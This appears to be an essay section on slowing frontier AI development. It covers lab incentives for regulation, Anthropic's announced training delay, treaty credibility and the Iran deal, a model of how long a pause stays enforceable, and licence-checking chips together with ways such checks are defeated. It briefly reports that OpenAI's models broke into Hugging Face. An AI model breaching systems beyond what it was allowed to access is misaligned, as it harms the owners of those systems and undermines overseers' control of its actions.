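In the middle range, both companies would gain from a law that kept them to the safe pace, so they have reason to ask for one. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon agreed. They may think the risk is high enough to make joint restraint preferable. Critics suspect they want protection from smaller competitors, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

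*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* gives an example in which the company that builds a general model and the one that adapts it can want a law for a similar reason. Each unit of safety in the final product earns one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. With no law, each adds 0.25, the product has a safety of 0.5, and each makes 0.19. If each added 0.5, safety would double and each would make 0.25.

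The company that builds the model and the company that adapts it cannot reach a safety of 1 by agreement, because the adapter moves last. Once the builder has added its 0.5, the adapter earns the most by adding only 0.25. The adapter then makes 0.31 and the builder 0.13, which is less than the builder would have made with no agreement. A law that requires a safety of 0.5 from the builder and 1 from the finished product prevents this. If the law instead requires only 0.49 from the finished product, the builder adds nothing, the adapter does all the work for almost no profit, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

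*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a law that punishes companies only for breaking voluntary safety pledges. In the model, companies race for a prize and can skip precautions to go faster, at the risk of a disaster that costs them everything. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the effect of regulation depends on the chance of disaster. Below 33%, companies do better on average by skipping precautions, and penalizing every careless company does harm. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but carelessness spreads. Han and colleagues find that punishing only broken pledges improves outcomes in the higher range and avoids the harm that penalizing every careless company does in the lower one.

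"Better" here counts only the companies' winnings, which makes skipping precautions look far too attractive when a disaster would hurt everyone else. But the idea is close to California's law, which fines companies for breaking frameworks they wrote themselves. A company can avoid such a fine by promising less and writing "may" instead of "will". So far, Zhu's counts do not show this happening. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments before the law took effect and 72% afterwards. Anthropic instead keeps its legal duties in a separate document from its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy.

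### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to use the time to improve security and alignment. It had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier.

Economists call an action a costly signal if it persuades people because someone insincere would not accept the loss it involves. The six-week delay would cost a lab that earns $50 billion a year about $1.2 billion if the next model would raise its revenue by a fifth. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI paused its own training in the summer, but Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for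 safety slowdown* (2026). Outsiders learn less about a company's priorities when it pauses after an accident than when it pauses without one.

The delay may cost much less than $1.2 billion. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so its chips and researchers need not sit idle, and the final model may reach customers less than six weeks late. Labs also postpone training runs for ordinary engineering reasons, and outsiders cannot check whether that happened here. A lab that cared only about its image might well pay for six weeks of good publicity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

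Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had made a related complaint about Anthropic's earlier, temporary slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic has accepted much of this. When it proposed a global way to slow AI development, it said leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. By that standard, a delay that one lab announces and nobody else can verify is weak evidence.

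Anthropic's six-week wait could still matter to the other labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a leader that slows down gives its rivals a reason to expect restraint, and they may slow down too. If the other labs use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will have less reason to wait next time. In early December it was too soon to know how they would respond.

Anthropic could make the delay more convincing by publishing, before January, the security and alignment work it has to finish before training starts, and by letting an outside evaluator confirm that the work is done. It would then be risking its reputation on something others could check. If training begins in January without these steps, outsiders will be unable to tell the delay from a change of schedule.

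## Commitments between states

An American law could slow every American lab but no Chinese one. Slowing both takes an agreement between governments, and no court can force a powerful government to keep one. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states accept its authority, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. States therefore have to make their promises believable in other ways.

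### Tied hands and sunk costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can show other states that a threat or promise is serious. A leader who ties hands arranges to suffer later for backing down, for example by making a public pledge that voters would resent seeing broken. A leader who sinks costs spends money that can't be recovered, for example on mobilising troops. Sunk costs don't make backing down any harder, since the money is gone either way, but they can persuade other states because a leader who wasn't serious would be less willing to spend it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

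Suppose the United States wants China to believe that it will respect a limit on training runs. Building inspection rooms in American data centres would be a sunk cost. A statute that let a court halt any run above the limit would tie the president's hands.

A public promise ties a leader's hands only if someone will punish the leader for breaking it, and studies of past crises have found few cases in which voters punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. A president who broke an AI agreement "to stay ahead of China" might even gain votes. A legal obstacle to breaking the agreement is therefore safer than relying on the prospect of embarrassment.

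Ratification uses both methods. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a president has to spend time and call in favours to get it, and other states learn that the promise has support in both parties. But leaving is much easier than joining. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) describes withdrawal clauses as pervasive, and American presidents have used them without asking the Senate. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2. President Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew in June 2002.

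Exit clauses help governments sign, and a notice period gives the other parties time to respond. For AI, the right length depends on how much a departing state could do before the others caught up. Six months is a long time if the chips and staff for a large training run are already in place. An agreement could also keep some obligations in force after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, which investors used against Spain, promises to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Congress can also make leaving harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that law.

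Each state also needs to see whether the other is keeping its word. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors for an AI agreement would count chips, visit data centres and compare training records with electricity use. Their access could expose valuable secrets, such as how a lab trains its models, so states may refuse inspections even if they intend to comply.

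### What good compliance can hide

States keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without any threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, warn that this may show only that most treaties ask for little. They compare treaties to a school orchestra, which can rehearse less and still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. Counting its mistakes doesn't show whether rehearsals matter, just as counting treaty violations doesn't show whether enforcement matters.

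A treaty can be called deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In one example, two countries each have tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country would punish a violation for two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

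The record of arms control fits this argument fairly well. The 1972 SALT agreement froze missile launchers at roughly the numbers the United States and the Soviet Union already had or were building. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let their total nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. As trade rules became deeper, governments strengthened enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that the 1991 START treaty cut warheads by 40% with little enforcement, but they point out that the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards, so nobody knows how many weapons it would have built without the treaty.

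If states agreed to require every frontier developer to test its models before release, compliance would probably be excellent, because the leading American labs already do this. That compliance would not help predict whether states would obey a limit on training, which would require them to give up far more.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tested whether a treaty promise affects what countries do when there is almost no enforcement. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports and other current bills. They cannot withdraw the promise, and the IMF rarely punishes those who break it. Simmons followed 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 and controlled for economic conditions. The predicted chance that a country would restrict payments was 87% without the commitment and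 69% with it. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and disappeared by the sixth year.

Simmons concluded that governments kept the promise because they wanted to protect their reputation with investors. They were more likely to break it if their neighbours had, and less likely if they had a strong record of respecting law at home. Being a democracy made no measurable difference.

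The countries that signed might have behaved well anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that signers began to change about four years before signing, when the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. After a statistical correction for unmeasured differences between signers and non-signers, the treaty reduced restrictions by 13 points in the first year and by almost nothing later. She thinks the treaty mostly screens, because the effort of qualifying keeps out governments that would not comply, much as a sunk cost does.

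Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, and that governments may have brought their policies into line before signing because they intended to sign. They also showed that most of the difference between the two estimates came from other modelling choices. Correcting for selection reduced the first-year effect only from 13.7 points to 9.8. When they compared signers with similar non-signers, the effect was again close to the original estimate.

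Both sides find an effect in the first year but disagree about its size and how long it lasts. The IMF promise was also easier to keep than an AI limit would be, since keeping a currency open did not risk letting a military rival get ahead. An AI agreement could still use the screening effect. If states had to declare their data centres and admit inspectors before joining, those planning to cheat would be less likely to apply.

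### The Iran nuclear deal

The United States' exit from the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers is a clear recent case of a state leaving an agreement that the other side was keeping. Iran agreed to limit its stock of enriched uranium to 202.8 kg and its enrichment level to 3.67%, which is suitable for power stations, whereas weapons use about 90%. It shipped about 11,000 kg of enriched uranium abroad, dismantled or stored most of its centrifuges and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the six powers lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

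The IAEA reported every quarter that Iran was within the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran slightly exceeded a separate limit on heavy water twice in 2016 and corrected it both times. On May 8, 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. He called it too weak and too short, and brought back US sanctions. The next day, the IAEA's director confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

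| Date | Enriched uranium (kg) | Highest enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit under the deal | 202.8 | 3.67% |
| May 2018, when the US left | 124 | 3.67% |
| July 2019 | 205 | 4.5% |
| November 2019 | 372 | 4.5% |
| November 2020 | 2,443 | 4.5% |
| February 2021 | 2,968 | 20% |
| June 2025, before Israel's attack | 9,875 | 60% |

Iran stayed within the deal's limits for almost 14 months after the American withdrawal. It then broke them in steps that it announced in advance, usually about 60 days apart, while inspectors watched. The deal's text recorded Iran's position that new sanctions would entitle it to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". By June 2025 Iran had 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

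The timing suggests that the withdrawal prompted the breaches, but other causes probably influenced them. In May 2019 the United States stopped letting Iran ship surplus uranium abroad, which made the stockpile limit harder to keep, though Iran could have enriched less. The 60-day steps also pressured European governments to make up for Iran's lost oil sales. The increase to 20% enrichment followed the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020, and the increase to 60% came days after sabotage at Iran's main enrichment plant in April 2021. Iran may also have wanted the option of building a bomb all along, in which case the withdrawal gave it an excuse.

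Iran's worst breaches of the nuclear deal came after President Biden took office in January 2021 and offered to rejoin it. In the talks that followed, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. Biden could not give one. The deal had never been a treaty, and 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in a 2015 open letter that the next president could end it "with the stroke of a pen". The ease with which the United States had left the deal made a new American promise less credible.

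Iran's concessions were also harder to reverse than those of the United States. Iran needed years to rebuild its stockpile, while the United States could restore sanctions with a signature. An AI agreement in which China opened its data centres in exchange for American chips would have the same flaw, since China could not take back the secrets it had revealed, and the United States has repeatedly stopped and restarted chip sales. To avoid this, the chips would have to arrive in stages that matched the inspections.

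### A pause that gets harder to keep

The Iran deal capped centrifuges as well as uranium, so the year of warning did not shrink quickly while Iran complied. An AI pause might not preserve warning time in this way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop improving their AI models but keep adding computing power. Neither gets ahead, but a secret programme could move faster with each month that passes, so the other country would have less time to detect and respond to it.

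In the main example, one country leads by six months. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that contribution disappears as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months in both countries. If both kept to the pause for a year and the follower then started cheating, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

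Gan then asks whether the agreement is worth keeping. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors find the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time is about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more.

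| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Average months inspectors can take to find it | Payoff after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Once the payoff in the last column falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. That happens at month 18.9, though the timing depends heavily on the assumptions.

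| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

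The example also ends at 31.8 months, because too little of the planned 36-month pause then remains for cheating to succeed. In the last row, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short at the original inspection cost but long enough if inspection costs half as much. Countries with similar resources therefore depend most on cheap inspection.

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. This five-year pause would last more than three times as long as the agreement in the main example.

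The payoffs and inspection costs are invented, so the dates are only illustrative. In Gan's model, being overtaken is a serious loss even though, in the main example, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. The model also omits false alarms, secrets that inspectors might learn and renegotiation. Repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, while false alarms could make it harder. With a 32% chance of detection in time, a country that cheated despite the deterrent would succeed 68% of the time, so governments that feared a catastrophe would want a much higher chance of detection.

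The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. A pause has a time limit because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also capped the number of chips would delay or remove that limit. States that wanted a long pause would need a rule on computing power as well as a rule on models.

### The employees' request

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its successors faster than people can follow.

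A statement calling for new tools that can slow automated model development had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI said it hoped to help build the tools through work led by the US government (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, Axios reported.

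Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, so it is a weak signal by Fearon's standard. A sceptic could add that companies lose nothing by asking for tools that don't exist. But the request addresses the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, that a lab cannot safely slow down alone. Experts told Nolan that labs want neutral rules and proof that everyone has slowed. Gan's results give a reason to build the tools early, because a pause that begins with expensive inspection may fail immediately.

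### Chips that enforce their own limits

One candidate tool is the chip itself. Engineers have proposed three main functions for it, all of which rely on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer stores inside the chip so that nobody can read it out. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip.

A location check measures how long the chip takes to answer:

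1. A trusted server in, for example, Singapore sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time taken.

Signals in optical cable travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer returns to Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. The method also works poorly over short distances. Hong Kong, where most of the licensed H200s had to stay, borders Shenzhen, and the difference in signal time is a fraction of a millisecond.

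A usage limit could stop a chip after a set number of operations, or allow fast connections only within a fixed group of chips. At 40% of their top speed, about 8,000 H200s would take a year to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A group of 256 would take 31 years, but it could still run finished models for customers. Developers could try to train across many groups over slower links, so the limit would slow a large run without making it impossible.

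A time-limited licence makes the chip depend on regular permission:

1. The chip works for a fixed period, say 90 days.
2. Before the period ends, the licensing authority signs a new licence for that particular chip.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its hardware, and checks that the licence is newer than the last one.
4. If no valid licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

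Some of the technology for AI chips that need licences signed by several governments already exists. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can sign statements about their identity and the software they run. In December 2025 the company confirmed that it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. Intel has sold server processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. No AI chip on sale is known to need a licence signed by even one government.

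### Who holds the keys

A licence system binds the chip's owner but not whoever signs the licences, and whose promise becomes more believable depends on who signs them.

| Who signs | Whose promise becomes firmer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The US government alone | Foreign buyers' promise to respect limits | Washington can cut buyers off or raise its demands |
| The buyer's own government | Its companies' promise | That government can lift the limit whenever it likes |
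| A foreign state or international body, for chips in the United States | The American government's promise to limit its own labs | American labs depend on outsiders to keep running |
| Any three of five states together | The promise of each of the five | Three states can agree to shut out the other two |

If only Washington holds the key, a Malaysian data centre can prove that it follows the rules, but it has a new reason to fear that they will change. Washington could demand better terms every 90 days. American control therefore strengthens a buyer's commitment to the rules but weakens the American commitment to keep supplying that buyer.

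A foreign-held key over American chips would do the most to stop a president from abandoning a limit, because lifting the limit would require a foreign signature. For the same reason, it is the option least likely to win approval in Washington.

Shared control avoids giving one state that much power. Cryptographers can split a key so that any three of five holders must sign together. The United States could not renew licences above an agreed limit without two partners' signatures, and no single state could shut down another's chips, because blocking a renewal would take three refusals. A system with only two holders is worse, because either can block every renewal if both must sign, and either can ignore the limit if one signature is enough.

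States that share the licensing key would also have to share control of the key that approves software updates. If Nvidia alone can change the code that checks licences, an American president could order the company to remove the check.

### Objections to enforcement in hardware

Governments may refuse to run their economies on machines that another state can switch off. In July 2025, Chinese regulators suspected Nvidia's H20 chip of having flaws, including location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches. Allies also worry about this kind of dependence. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and European governments built their own satellite system, Galileo, partly because the American military controlled GPS. Shared keys weaken this objection but don't remove it, since a state would still depend on at least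 two others.

Security flaws are a more immediate problem. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that deliberately slowed down when customers used them to mine cryptocurrency. The company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model within weeks, and by 2022 miners had found a way around it on most of the others. A state could also attack the chip itself in a laboratory and extract its private key, which would let a computer in Singapore answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. Remote shutdown would also attract attackers, because one stolen licensing key could let them hold thousands of data centres to ransom. AI models that find software flaws make both kinds of attack easier.

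Buyers can also turn to chips without such controls. China already steers its companies towards domestic chips, and visible American controls would give other countries a reason to do the same. Some buyers might accept location checks in exchange for faster licences or larger quantities, but a rival state has less to gain from this. A US–China agreement would therefore have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and each side would need to inspect the other's factories to confirm that the controls were in place.

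Existing chips are less of an obstacle than they seem. If total computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, chips made before a given date provide only about 6% of it two years later. But a state could hide some of them, and old chips would matter most in secret programmes.

Most of these objections are weaker for a chip that can report but cannot be switched off remotely. A stolen key would let an attacker lie about some chips, but not shut them all down, and no government would gain a new way to threaten its customers. Such a chip could help inspectors notice that someone had broken a limit, but could not enforce it. In Gan's example, cheaper inspection extends an agreement by about a year, so states could start with reporting and add remote shutdown only once they trust whoever would hold the keys.
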